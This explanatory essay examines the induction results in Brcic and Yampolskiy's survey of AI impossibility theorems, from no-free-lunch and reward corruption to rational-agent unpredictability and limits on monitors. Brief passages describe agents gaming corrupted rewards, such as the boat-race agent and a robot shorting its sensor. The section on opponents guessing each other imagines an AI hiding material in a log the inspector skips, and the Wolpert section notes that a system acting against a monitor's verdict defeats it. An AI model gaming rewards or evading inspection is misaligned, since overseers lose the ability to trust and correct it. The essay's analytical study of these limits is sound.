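# The induction category in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey of AI impossibility results

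## What does the survey claim, and how does it sort impossibility results?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that a problem, as stated, has no solution under given assumptions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a machine could list the axioms, some true statement about numbers can't be proved from them. Alan Turing showed a few years later that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023), Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy survey results like these that bear on artificial intelligence. They draw the results from logic, control theory, economics, moral philosophy and AI safety research, and sort them by the kind of obstacle behind each one.

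Brcic is a computer scientist at the University of Zagreb who also writes about AI risk for general readers. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has published papers arguing that people cannot fully predict, explain or control advanced AI. Several of those arguments are entries in the survey.

Brcic and Yampolskiy offer the theorems as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for people working on AI safety and policy. Nobody knows what a very capable AI will look like, but a theorem about what no AI can do would apply to all of them, so researchers can rule out some options before they choose a design. They call this the most prudent approach to long-term AI safety, and would like the field to start from hypothesized limits and work inwards to current technology instead of reacting to each new system. Brcic writes in *AI and Existential Risk*, the first post of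 a popular series on the survey, that the danger lies in systems that combine high performance, wide generality and significant agency. No such systems existed at the time.

Brcic and Yampolskiy mainly conclude that the limits on deduction rule out any 100% guarantee that an AI system is secure. They are more hopeful about induction, because impossibility results are much less strict when a reasoner can settle for probabilities. They also concede that some of the theorems they collected are too specific, or depend too much on unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

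The first preprint of the survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), came out in September 2021 and included one original theorem, about AI systems that explain their decisions. The revised preprint of February 2022 had three. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the journal version on 25 August 2023 in an issue dated 2024, so some bibliographies list it as Brcic and Yampolskiy (2024). The journal version also has a revised conclusion, which bears on whether testing can replace proof.

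Brcic and Yampolskiy write in what they call "lawyerese", meaning careful wording without strict formalization, so that more people can read the survey. They define a system as "any non-empty part of the universe" and consider it safe if it avoids leaving the set of states it desires. They say that safety work looks for worst-case guarantees, modelled as a game against an ideal adversary, but they also allow for weaker guarantees that hold only in specified conditions.

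The new proofs are also in words. In one of the three new theorems, "misaligned embodiment", someone accidentally copies an agent that cares only about its own reward. The two agents have the same abilities, and each wants the same scarce resource for itself, so neither can perfectly control the other. That is roughly the whole argument, and it's plausible, but its terms are too loose for anyone to check it line by line as they could Gödel's proof. The survey's main table still lists both results as proved, with the newer one marked "proof sketch".

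### Capacity disparity and the five mechanisms

What holds the classification together is an idea that Brcic and Yampolskiy call capacity disparity. Reasoning often runs between two domains of different size, for instance from a handful of observations to a general rule, or from a short list of axioms to all the truths of arithmetic. The smaller domain doesn't contain enough to settle everything in the larger one. Going from large to small has its own cost, because information gets lost on the way. The authors' word for the form that this mismatch takes is "mechanism", and they distinguish five:

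- Deduction means deriving conclusions from axioms by proof. Turing's result is the standard example. Suppose some program could forecast, for every program, whether it stops. Someone could then write a program that looks up the forecast about itself and does the opposite, so the forecast would be wrong. Most of the survey's deduction results use a version of this trick.
- Induction means inferring a general rule or a future case from a finite set of observations. A driverless car may have braked for every pedestrian in every test drive. That record fits the rule "it always brakes", and it fits just as well the rule "it brakes except in one situation that no tester tried".
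- Indistinguishability covers cases where different causes produce the same data. If a thermometer shows only the average temperature of two rooms, no number of readings will reveal which room is warmer.
- Tradeoffs arise when several goals conflict. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.
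- Intractability means that a solution exists in principle but costs too much time, memory or attention. A correct mathematical proof can be too long for any person to survey.

Capacity disparity fits some of the five categories better than others. With deduction and induction, it is fairly clear what is small and what is large. With tradeoffs, it compares the volume of outcomes a decision-maker could reach if every goal could be maximized at once with the volume actually available, which seems more like an analogy. Brcic and Yampolskiy claim that the idea neatly covers all the theorems, but they introduce it as an intuition and give no single definition of size for all five categories. It is probably best to treat it as a way to look for new results, which is one of the uses they intend.

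The second axis, "domain", has two values. Symbolic results concern formal mathematical models, and data results concern empirical systems that learn from observations. Brcic and Yampolskiy compare this to the way mathematicians and physicists use the word "theory": a mathematical theory is a self-sufficient set of principles, while new data can always overturn a physical one. Many real systems are hybrids. They intend the axis to help engineers who combine hand-written logic with learned components.

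Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the two axes as independent, and this is true for deduction, whose results appear in more than one domain. Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's halting result to nearly any other property of a program's behavior, belongs to the symbolic domain, while the finding that certain learning problems are undecidable belongs to the data domain. But every induction entry falls in the data domain, as one might expect, since induction by definition starts from observations. The second axis therefore adds nothing to the first for induction.

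### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The induction category draws on two puzzles from philosophy. David Hume published the older one in 1739. A person who has always found bread nourishing expects the next loaf to be nourishing too, and Hume asked what argument supports that expectation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume as arguing that the inference needs the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Neither of the two ways to argue for that premise works. A proof from reason alone would have to show that denying the premise leads to a contradiction, but anyone can imagine the next loaf being poisonous without contradicting themselves. Arguing from experience that the future will resemble the past because it has done so until now assumes the premise. Hume didn't deny that people make such inferences, often successfully,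 and he attributed the practice to habit.

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" poses the problem differently. Even if the future resembles the past, we still need to know in which respects. Define an object as "grue" if it is observed before a certain time *t* and is green, or is not observed before *t* and is blue. Every emerald observed before *t* is then both green and grue. Someone who extends "green" to all emeralds expects an emerald first observed after *t* to be green, while someone who extends "grue" expects it to be blue. Their predictions contradict each other even though they have the same evidence and use the same rule of inference.

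For both puzzles, the survey cites Goodman's *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), which uses marbles rather than emeralds and doesn't mention Hume. In Goodman's example, someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of 99 days up to VE day, and each marble is red. Goodman defines a predicate "S", which applies to marbles that are red and drawn by VE day, or non-red and drawn later. All 99 marbles are S, so under the theories of confirmation current at the time, the evidence supports the prediction that the hundredth will also be S, and therefore not red.

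Goodman argues that the problem doesn't depend on the date built into S, which is the obvious thing to object to. Defining S as "red and not marble 100, or not red and marble 100" causes the same trouble without referring to time. People clearly choose which patterns to project, but in 1946 Goodman knew of no satisfactory account of how they do it.

The survey draws more on Goodman than on Hume. Its treatment of induction rests mainly on the no-free-lunch theorems, by which all learning methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe these theorems as a formal version of Goodman's riddle. They take this from Lauc (2018), *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, which argues against the common view among machine-learning researchers that the theorems restate Hume. Lauc notes that for any concept a learner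 gets right on new cases, there is a grue-like concept that agrees with it on all the training data and gives the opposite answer everywhere else, so the problem is that the data permit too many conclusions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a reading based on Hume, on which the theorems support the first half of his dilemma because they show that a learning algorithm can always perform badly without contradiction. This reading seems compatible with Goodman's, but Goodman's suits the survey better because capacity disparity here means that there are more candidate rules than the evidence can distinguish. Goodman's reading also shows that a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a set of assumptions by which it prefers some rules (green) over others that fit the data equally well (grue).

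### Where induction ends and indistinguishability begins

Brcic and Yampolskiy describe indistinguishability as a special case of induction but give it its own category. The example of the two rooms shows why. Suppose the temperatures are *a* and *b*, and the thermometer shows their average, (*a* + *b*)/2, with some noise. After ten readings, an observer has only a rough idea of the average. With more readings, the estimate converges to the true average if the noise cancels out over time. This is the induction problem, in which several answers remain possible after any finite number of observations, but the right one can be found in the limit.

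However, more readings will never separate *a* from *b*, because rooms at 18 and 22 degrees give the same average as two rooms at 20. The function from causes to data is non-injective, meaning that it sends different inputs to the same output. All the pairs with the same average form what Brcic and Yampolskiy call an equivalence class. When they discuss induction, they ignore differences within a class and ask only whether a learner can find the right class. Under induction, the learner can find it in the limit but not with certainty from a finite sample, while under indistinguishability it can never tell the members of the class apart.

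A guarantee that a learner will succeed "in the limit" offers little practical assurance. LORIA's *No free lunch theorems*, a teaching page from a French computer science laboratory, explains that for any learning algorithm and any finite training sample, there is some distribution of the data on which the algorithm performs poorly, even if it would reach the best possible model given endless data. Learning in the limit also requires assumptions. If the world can produce any sequence of observations, earlier observations never determine the next one, and no learner is sure to settle on the truth, even in the limit.

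Some problems face both obstacles. Brcic and Yampolskiy give the example of a computer that tries to learn what people want by watching what they do. Behavior results from preferences and a way of planning, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Watching more games of the same kind doesn't show which explanation is right, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to settle it either. The computer has also seen only a finite amount of behavior.

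Brcic and Yampolskiy don't always apply their own distinction consistently. They place their theorem on explanations, "unfairness of explainability", under induction. It concerns a person who has to judge an AI's decision by the explanation that comes with it, when many explanations fit the same decision. In their proof, they call this "an indistinguishability issue", and nothing in the theorem suggests that the person would reach the truth by seeing more decisions. They could as easily have placed it under indistinguishability.

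### The fourteen induction entries

The main table of the journal version has 44 named entries, 14 of which are marked as induction. The right-hand column below gives Brcic and Yampolskiy's verdict on each, with their qualifications in quotation marks.

| Entry | What it is about | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| No Free Lunch, supervised learning | Comparing methods that learn from labelled examples | Yes |
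| No Free Lunch, optimization | Comparing methods that search for the best solution | Yes |
| Free lunches in continuous spaces, quantum machine learning, coevolutionary problems and metalearning | Settings where some methods do beat others | Yes |
| Unpredictability of rational agents | Players who are unsure of each other's payoffs | Yes |
| Physical limits on inference | Reasoners inside the universe they reason about | Yes |
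| Reward corruption unsolvability | Learning from a reward signal that may be wrong | Yes |
| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | Foreseeing the actions of a smarter system | Yes, "definition of superhuman?" |
| Impossibility of unambiguous communication | Ambiguity in natural language | Yes, "under strict assumptions" |
| Unfairness of explainability | Judging a decision by its explanation | Yes, "proof sketch" |
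| Limited self-awareness | An agent's knowledge of its own processes | Yes, "proof sketch" |
| (Anti)codifiability thesis | Writing morality down as rules | No |
| k-incomprehensibility | A measure of how hard something is to comprehend | No, "just definitions" |
| Goodhart's law | Measures that people turn into targets | No |
| Campbell's law | Indicators that drive social decisions | No |

That makes six entries proved outright, four proved with a qualification and four not proved. All four qualified entries rest at least partly on work by Brcic or Yampolskiy, and two of them are new in the survey. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge the unproved group in their conclusion, where they say they have divided the results into proven theorems and conjectures.

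"Physical limits on inference" appears under both deduction and induction. It refers mainly to work by the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert, who also proved the original no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert studied devices that draw conclusions about a universe they are part of. His results concern proof as well as prediction, observation and control, so neither label covers them all.

The "free lunches" entry, one of the six outright proofs, covers settings in which some methods outperform others because the problems have enough structure for a learner to exploit, so it isn't an impossibility result.

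## What do the induction results about learning and measurement prove?

Brcic and Yampolskiy call the no-free-lunch theorems the basic building blocks of the induction category. Wolpert published the first of them in 1996. It concerns supervised learning, in which a program uses a training set *d*, a sample of inputs with their right answers, to work out the answers for new inputs. An unknown target function *f* gives the right answer for every possible input, and the program produces a hypothesis *h*, its guess at the whole of *f*. Wolpert counts only *h*'s errors on inputs outside *d*, because otherwise a program could score well by memorizing *d*.

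According to this theorem, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on unseen inputs when averaged uniformly over all possible target functions. On this average, a carefully designed neural network does no better than random guessing. This holds for common ways of scoring errors, such as counting wrong answers, but not for all of them.

The theorem follows from a more general formula, which Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, sets out for the probability of ending up with an error of size *c*:

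P(*c* | *d*) = Σ P(*h* | *d*) · P(*f* | *d*) · *M*(*f*, *h*), summed over all *f* and *h*

The first factor is the probability that the algorithm produces hypothesis *h* from the data. The second is the probability that *f* is the true function given the data, which the algorithm can't influence. *M* links the two by recording which pairs of *f* and *h* lead to an error of size *c*. The sum is an inner product, which measures how well the two distributions align. A learner does well if it tends to guess functions that are likely to be true. If all functions are equally likely at the start, those that fit the data remain equally likely afterwards, so the learner has no reason to favour one of them over another.

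### Eight situations, five tests

Suppose a system can face eight situations and behaves either safely or unsafely in each. Testers have tried five of them, and the system was safe every time. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes for the three untested situations, all consistent with the test results. The system is safe in the sixth situation in four of these outcomes and unsafe in the other four. If all eight outcomes are weighted equally, predicting either "safe" or "unsafe" is right half the time, so the testers have learned nothing about the sixth situation from the first five. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version by the same counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With *n* inputs, *k* possible answers and *m* observations, *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data, and they split evenly over the possible answers at any unseen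 input.

A different starting assumption puts half the weight on "the system is always safe" before any tests and spreads the other half evenly over all 256 possible functions. Five safe results are certain if the system is always safe, and have a probability of 1/32 under the even spread. By Bayes' rule, observing them raises the weight on "always safe" to 32/33 and leaves 1/33 on the even spread. The probability that the sixth situation is safe is then 32/33 + ½ × 1/33 = 65/66, or about 98.5%.

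Both cases use the same data and differ only in the starting assumption. Someone could instead put half the weight on "safe in these five situations and unsafe in the other three". The same calculation would then make the sixth situation *unsafe* with probability 65/66. This is a version of Goodman's "grue". Most people would find this starting assumption absurd, but the test record can't show that it's wrong.

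### The version for optimization

Wolpert and William Macready published a counterpart for optimization in 1997. In this setting, a program searches for the input with the lowest value of some objective function, checking one input at a time. Its success can be scored by any measure based on the values found so far, such as the lowest value after *m* tries. The expected score, summed over all possible objective functions, is the same for every search algorithm, provided that revisited points never count as new tries. The reason is much the same as before. If all functions are equally likely, the values found so far can't be used to predict the next one, so it doesn't matter which new input the program checks.

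Suppose one program searches for low values by moving downhill and another by moving uphill. Each beats the other on "as many" functions, if we weight each win by its size. Wolpert's favorite example involves cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. It holds back part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest and keeps the one that does best on the held-back part. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that does worst. Under a uniform average, the two methods perform equally well. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct cases where anti-cross-validation wins and that hardly any scientist would use it, but notes that nobody has written down the assumption that justifies preferring cross-validation.

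Two algorithms with equal average performance can still differ in how much they win by, which might be a reason to prefer one. Algorithm A may beat B by a large amount on some functions, while B beats A by only smaller amounts but on more functions. Wolpert speculates that something like this might eventually justify cross-validation.

### Does the uniform average matter?

Wolpert agrees with the obvious objection that nobody thinks the world picks its functions at random. He says he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend it as a belief. He also proves a version without it, in which all algorithms again come out equal when averaged over every possible way of weighting the functions. Defending an algorithm therefore requires showing that the real world is non-uniform in a way that suits that algorithm, not just that it is non-uniform.

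According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, a set of equally likely functions gives no free lunch exactly when shuffling any function's values among the inputs always produces a function that is also in the set. In the example with eight situations, suppose that exactly one is unsafe and it could be any of them. Every order of testing then takes equally long on average to find it. But if the situations lie in a row and the danger always covers two neighbors, shuffling can separate the pair, so the theorem no longer applies. Testing every second situation then finds the danger within four tries, while testing from left to right can take seven. Igel and Toussaint report that very few sets of functions meet the shuffling condition, and that the ones people face in practice probably don't.

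This seems to be a good reason not to expect the theorem to describe real problems. But it doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because the tester had to know about the neighbors to choose the better order. Wolpert replies similarly to Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, who argued in 2013 that there is a free lunch if we accept Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. They give more weight to functions that a short computer program can produce, and some algorithms then do better than others. In Wolpert's view, this weighting is a particular assumption about the world and is consistent with the theorem.

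Learning theorists routinely prove that some methods are good. Sterkenburg (2021), in joint work with Peter Grünwald, asks how this can be true if picking the rule that fits the data worst is as good as picking the one that fits best. They answer that standard algorithms use a model as well as data. The user supplies this model, which is a limited set of candidate rules, and the proofs show that the algorithm will do nearly as well as the best candidate. If the only candidates are "always safe" and "always unsafe", one safe test is enough to choose between them. But the guarantee is of little use if none of the candidates is any good.

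Another reason, according to Wolpert, is that many of these proofs count errors over all inputs, including the ones in the training set. A situation drawn at random from the eight has a 5/8 chance of being a tested one, so "safe" is the right prediction 13/16 of the time even with equal weights, but it's right only half the time for the untested situations.

### Can anything justify an inductive bias?

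The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to answer Hume with a method called meta-induction, which gives more weight to prediction methods that have done well so far. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the kind of guarantee behind it. Suppose a predictor states probabilities and incurs a loss in bits, with each 50% forecast adding one bit. If a mixture of eight predictors starts with equal weights, its total loss will never exceed that of the best of the eight by more than three bits, whatever the sequence contains and however long it runs.

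This result needs no assumption about the world, but it guarantees only that the mixture will not do much worse than any predictor in it. If the data have no pattern, the mixture and its predictors all do badly. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), Wolpert replies to Schurz that, loosely speaking, for any two induction algorithms, as many starting assumptions favor the first as favor the second. He also points out that there are many free-lunch theorems.

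Ebtekar and colleagues show that the past success of our preference for simple patterns doesn't justify it either, because the counting argument still applies if we treat each past problem as a single example in one larger learning problem. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function. Every day, all the creatures face the same question, and those that answer it wrongly die. After three days, the survivors have all answered three questions correctly, but if the original population was an even mix of all functions, their survival rate on the fourth day is no better than chance. Selection can only strengthen a useful bias that was there from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think that nature did start with such a bias, because simple mechanisms arise by accident more often than complicated ones.

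They then defend Solomonoff induction, a method from 1964 that combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. In their version, the programs can look up all of the predictor's existing knowledge. They prove that, up to a constant, a rival method can outperform this one only to the extent that the rival's code contains extra information about the data. They acknowledge that no computer can carry out the method.

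Sterkenburg considers this drawback fatal to the idea of a universal learner. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct a sequence that the predictor never learns by choosing, at each step, an outcome to which it gave a probability of at most 50%. A computer could generate this sequence too. Turing's halting proof uses the same trick, so one of the sharpest limits on induction is really a deduction result. Computable approximations of Solomonoff induction fail in the same way. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and with a suitable choice of language, any computable method counts as an approximation. Sterkenburg advises finding out which biases a learning method has and where they are appropriate.

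Ebtekar and colleagues would answer the point about languages by giving the predictor access to every language it knows. Their theorem may well be the best available account of what an ideal learner would do. Still, according to both papers, a learner needs a bias that doesn't come from the data. The no-free-lunch entries seem to establish this, but they don't show that any particular bias is wrong or that learning usually fails.

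### Possibility results in a list of impossibilities

The "free lunches" entry grew between versions. The revised preprint of *Impossibility Results in AI* names two settings, continuous spaces and coevolutionary problems (where candidate solutions compete with each other). The journal version adds quantum machine learning and metalearning (learning how to learn), and its text also mentions Lattimore and Hutter's result. Schurz's work appears under metalearning, with the comment that such free lunches hold "under certain regularity assumptions". That description is strange, because the main attraction of Schurz's guarantee is that it holds for every sequence.

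Even for the supervised-learning entry, Brcic and Yampolskiy cite Wolpert's 1996 paper on the existence of a priori distinctions between learning algorithms, not his companion paper from the same year on the lack of them. It makes sense to discuss results that qualify the impossibility theorems alongside those theorems, but a reader who counts the rows marked "proved" will overestimate the number of proved impossibilities.

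### Learning from a reward that may be wrong

The "reward corruption" entry is closer to a practical problem in AI. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to get more of it. It can earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. In one boat-racing game, an agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but it lost every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

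In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function computes from the true one in a way that can vary by state. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knew from the start what kind of world it was in. If any reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible agent.

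The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. In the mirror world, a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and the corruption function compensates so that the agent observes the same rewards. It therefore behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in one world, it collects *t* − *G* in the other. In the world with the largest gap between the best achievable total, *M*, and the worst, *m*, the agent's regret is *M* − *G*. In that world's mirror, its regret is *G* − *m*. These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is half the gap or more. The robot can't avoid this regret by baking cakes instead of standing in the shower, because as far as it can tell, the cake reward could be the false one.

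Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since it allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. The result also fits poorly in the induction category, because the two worlds produce the same observations forever. More experience would never distinguish them, which makes this a case of indistinguishability by Brcic and Yampolskiy's own definition.

An agent can still have high regret even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can move around freely and high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues construct cases that meet all these conditions in which an agent that reasons carefully about possible corruption has an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With a hundred such states, that's 0.99 out of a possible 1.

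The agent can learn about the reward in the shower only by standing in the shower. It can do better if it can also learn about a state from other states, for example when a person evaluates a situation the agent is not in. Suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. If the agent can check each state's reward either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states, it can learn the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero. With one corrupt state, checking from three states is enough, because two correct reports outnumber a false one.

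This assumes that the errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the report. That is plausible for a faulty sensor but less so for a human evaluator who makes the same mistake everywhere. For such cases, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among good options instead of always taking the one that looks best. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

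### Goodhart, Campbell and rules for morality

The economist Charles Goodhart observed, when writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern applied the idea to university audits in 1997, and the usual version now is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more a social indicator drives decisions, the more people will distort it. The standard example is schools that drill their pupils for a test.

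Brcic and Yampolskiy mark both laws as not proved. This is still right for the general laws, because "good measure" has no fixed definition and some measures still work fairly well as targets. But there are proofs for special cases. The reward corruption theorem is one, if we treat the observed reward as the measure and the true reward as what matters. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions under which endlessly optimizing an incomplete measure drives the true value arbitrarily low. *Impossibility Results in AI* cites their work only in connection with human feedback.

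In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso published a result about language models that learn from an imperfect estimate of what people want, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. A model can reach an arbitrarily high score without becoming more useful if very large errors in the estimate are not rare enough, but optimizing the estimate does improve the model when they are. Whether Goodhart's law holds therefore depends on the kind of error in the measure, which a single "yes" or "no" in a table can't show.

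Campbell's law is about how people respond to incentives, so evidence from schools or police departments bears on it more directly than a theorem could. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask whether adding more measures would help, and note that companies already try this with "balanced scorecards" and run into similar problems.

The anticodifiability thesis, which Brcic and Yampolskiy trace to John McDowell's 1979 work and later writers, is that no set of written rules could match our moral intuitions in all circumstances. They call it a conjecture, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't support it. Those theorems show that too many rules fit any finite set of cases. Even if that means we can never identify the correct moral code from examples, one could still exist. Brcic and Yampolskiy don't seem to rely on the thesis, since they later propose educating people in an ethics "that is codifiable, more consistent,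 and adaptable".

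## What do the induction results about prediction say about advanced AI?

The learning results in the induction category mostly assume that the right answer stays the same while the learner looks for it. Prediction can be harder because a person, a market or a machine may react to the forecast or to how the forecaster acts on it.

### Guessing an opponent who is guessing too

The entry on rational agents rests mainly on a theorem by the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young. Their 2001 paper, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, starts with the game of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny heads up or tails up at the same time. If the coins match, B buys A a prize, and if they don't, A buys B one. When every prize is a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Neither can foresee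 the other's next coin, but each knows the odds the other is using, which is the best prediction possible in this case.

Foster and Young then change the prizes. A wins an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, B wins a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which coin shows heads. The players meet once a day and their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

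Suppose B has mostly alternated between heads and tails for ten days. A expects tails next and plays tails to match. If B is good at predicting A, she expects this and plays heads, so A's forecast was wrong. If A had predicted heads, he would have played heads too, and B would have wanted tails. Whatever definite choices they make, one of them would have done better by switching, so they can't both have predicted correctly. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

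However, a perfectly rational player randomizes only if both options have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, her payoffs, weighted by 0.127 and 0.873, must give the same total for heads and tails. Her forecast depends only on her initial beliefs and the coins so far, so she has finitely many possible forecasts on any given day. If her payoffs could be any numbers within some range, the probability that the totals are equal for one of those forecasts is zero. So on any given day, at least one player is predicting badly.

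James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Patient players are harder to analyze, because they might settle into elaborate patterns that their opponents could learn. Foster and Young prove that patience doesn't make good prediction possible. Roughly, if both players predicted well, neither could expect to win much from the other, and both would have to randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence in their tastes that has probability zero.

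Their theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all their options. Each player's payoffs differ from the standard ones by small random amounts that the other can't see. The players are perfectly rational, care at least somewhat less about the future than the present, and learn only from each other's actions. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rule they use. The average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero, however long the game goes on, though the player could still predict well in many rounds. The published abstract says only that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

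The players become predictable again if they know each other's payoffs, as in the dollar version. They also become predictable if each player's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved this in 1993 and called the condition a "grain of truth". John Nachbar pointed out that it is hard to meet in practice. If each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias, each will almost always respond by choosing heads or tails outright, so neither is doing what the other considers possible. The impossibility argument also depends on perfect rationality, so it doesn't cover a player who sometimes randomizes between two options that are only nearly as good as each other.

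Foster and Young add that an outside observer may find regularities in the players' average behavior even though the players can't predict each other. The difference between a player and an observer seems important for AI. Suppose an inspector has time to read one of two logs each day, and an AI system tries to hide something in the log that the inspector won't read. The inspector succeeds if their choices match and the system succeeds if they don't, so this is matching pennies, and if neither knows the other's payoffs exactly, the theorem may well apply. The inspector can still catch the system half the time, whatever it does, by tossing a coin to choose the log. The theorem doesn't apply to a researcher who studies recordings of a system that can't react to the research.

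For the same entry, Brcic and Yampolskiy also cite Koppl and Rosser's *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind* (2002). According to *Impossibility Results in AI*, that paper describes three limits on economic forecasting. First, forecasting the future at all has logical limits. Second, Bayesian forecasts, which update probabilities as data come in, can fail to converge when there are infinitely many unknown quantities. Third, no computer can forecast an economy perfectly if the people in it know its forecasting program. For example, if they know that the program predicts a price rise tomorrow, they may buy today and make the forecast wrong.

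### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore foresee the whole future. Wolpert (2017) proves in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts, even if that universe were deterministic.

His model makes few assumptions. It starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe and defines an "inference device" as a pair of functions on that set. One function gives the device's setup, including the question it is considering, and the other gives its answer, yes or no. The device can infer a quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, if for each possible value there is a setup for which it correctly answers "will it have this value?" in every history with that setup. People, computers and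 measuring instruments can all count as devices.

Every device has something it can't infer. Suppose that at ten o'clock, someone asks Laplace's intellect, "At eleven, will you be thinking something other than 'yes'?" It has to settle on an answer by eleven. If it is thinking "yes", the correct answer is no, and if it is thinking "no", the correct answer is yes. More computing power doesn't help, nor does a program that already contains the future value. Using a team of intellects doesn't help either, because the whole team counts as one device with its own unanswerable question.

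A different device may be able to correctly answer the question that this one can't. But two devices can't always infer each other if each can be in any setup regardless of the other's. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match and Alice only if they differ, so they can't both be right. This is matching pennies again, but without preferences or learning.

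The limit on mutual inference can nearly disappear when probabilities are taken into account. Wolpert constructs a case in which two devices infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, by making the troublesome combinations of questions very rare. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite this work to support their optimism about probabilities. Wolpert's next result is less encouraging. If each device has two equally likely setups, and the two devices' setups are statistically independent, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4, on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing. Both can reach 1/2, for instance, if each answers one question about the other perfectly and guesses on the remaining one. How much probabilities help therefore depends on how likely each combination of questions is.

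Wolpert's theorems seem to have modest practical implications for AI. They rule out a monitor that is guaranteed to be right about everything, including itself, but don't rule out one that is always right about a particular danger, unless the danger depends on the monitor's answer in a way that can make the answer wrong. A system that read the monitor's verdict and then did the opposite would create that dependence, so it would make sense to keep the verdict from the system.

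### Yampolskiy's proof about smarter systems

The entry on superhuman AI is the one most directly about advanced systems. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. A journal published the paper in 2020, and Yampolskiy repeats the proof word for word in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It has four steps:

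1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. This would make the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that nobody can predict *all* of a system's decisions. The ones a person can't predict might be few and unimportant. For example, a beginner can often foresee a grandmaster's next move when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece. Yampolskiy partly agrees, saying that the result doesn't rule out predictions that are better than random.

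The third step also seems doubtful. Someone could predict a chess program's moves by running an identical copy of it, or in principle by working through its code with pencil and paper, but we wouldn't normally call that person a brilliant chess player. Even if the person and the copy together are as smart as the program, they don't contradict the definition, which compares the superintelligence with people, not with people who have a copy of it. If the proof excludes such tools, it doesn't cover overseers who use them.

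In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy raise two criticisms of the proof, which one of them wrote. The proof depends on a definition of "unaligned superhuman intelligence" but never states one. It also does not rule out predictions that are occasionally imperfect but precise enough to be useful, so they ask how much predictability would be enough. The table in the revised preprint marks the proof as not rigorous.

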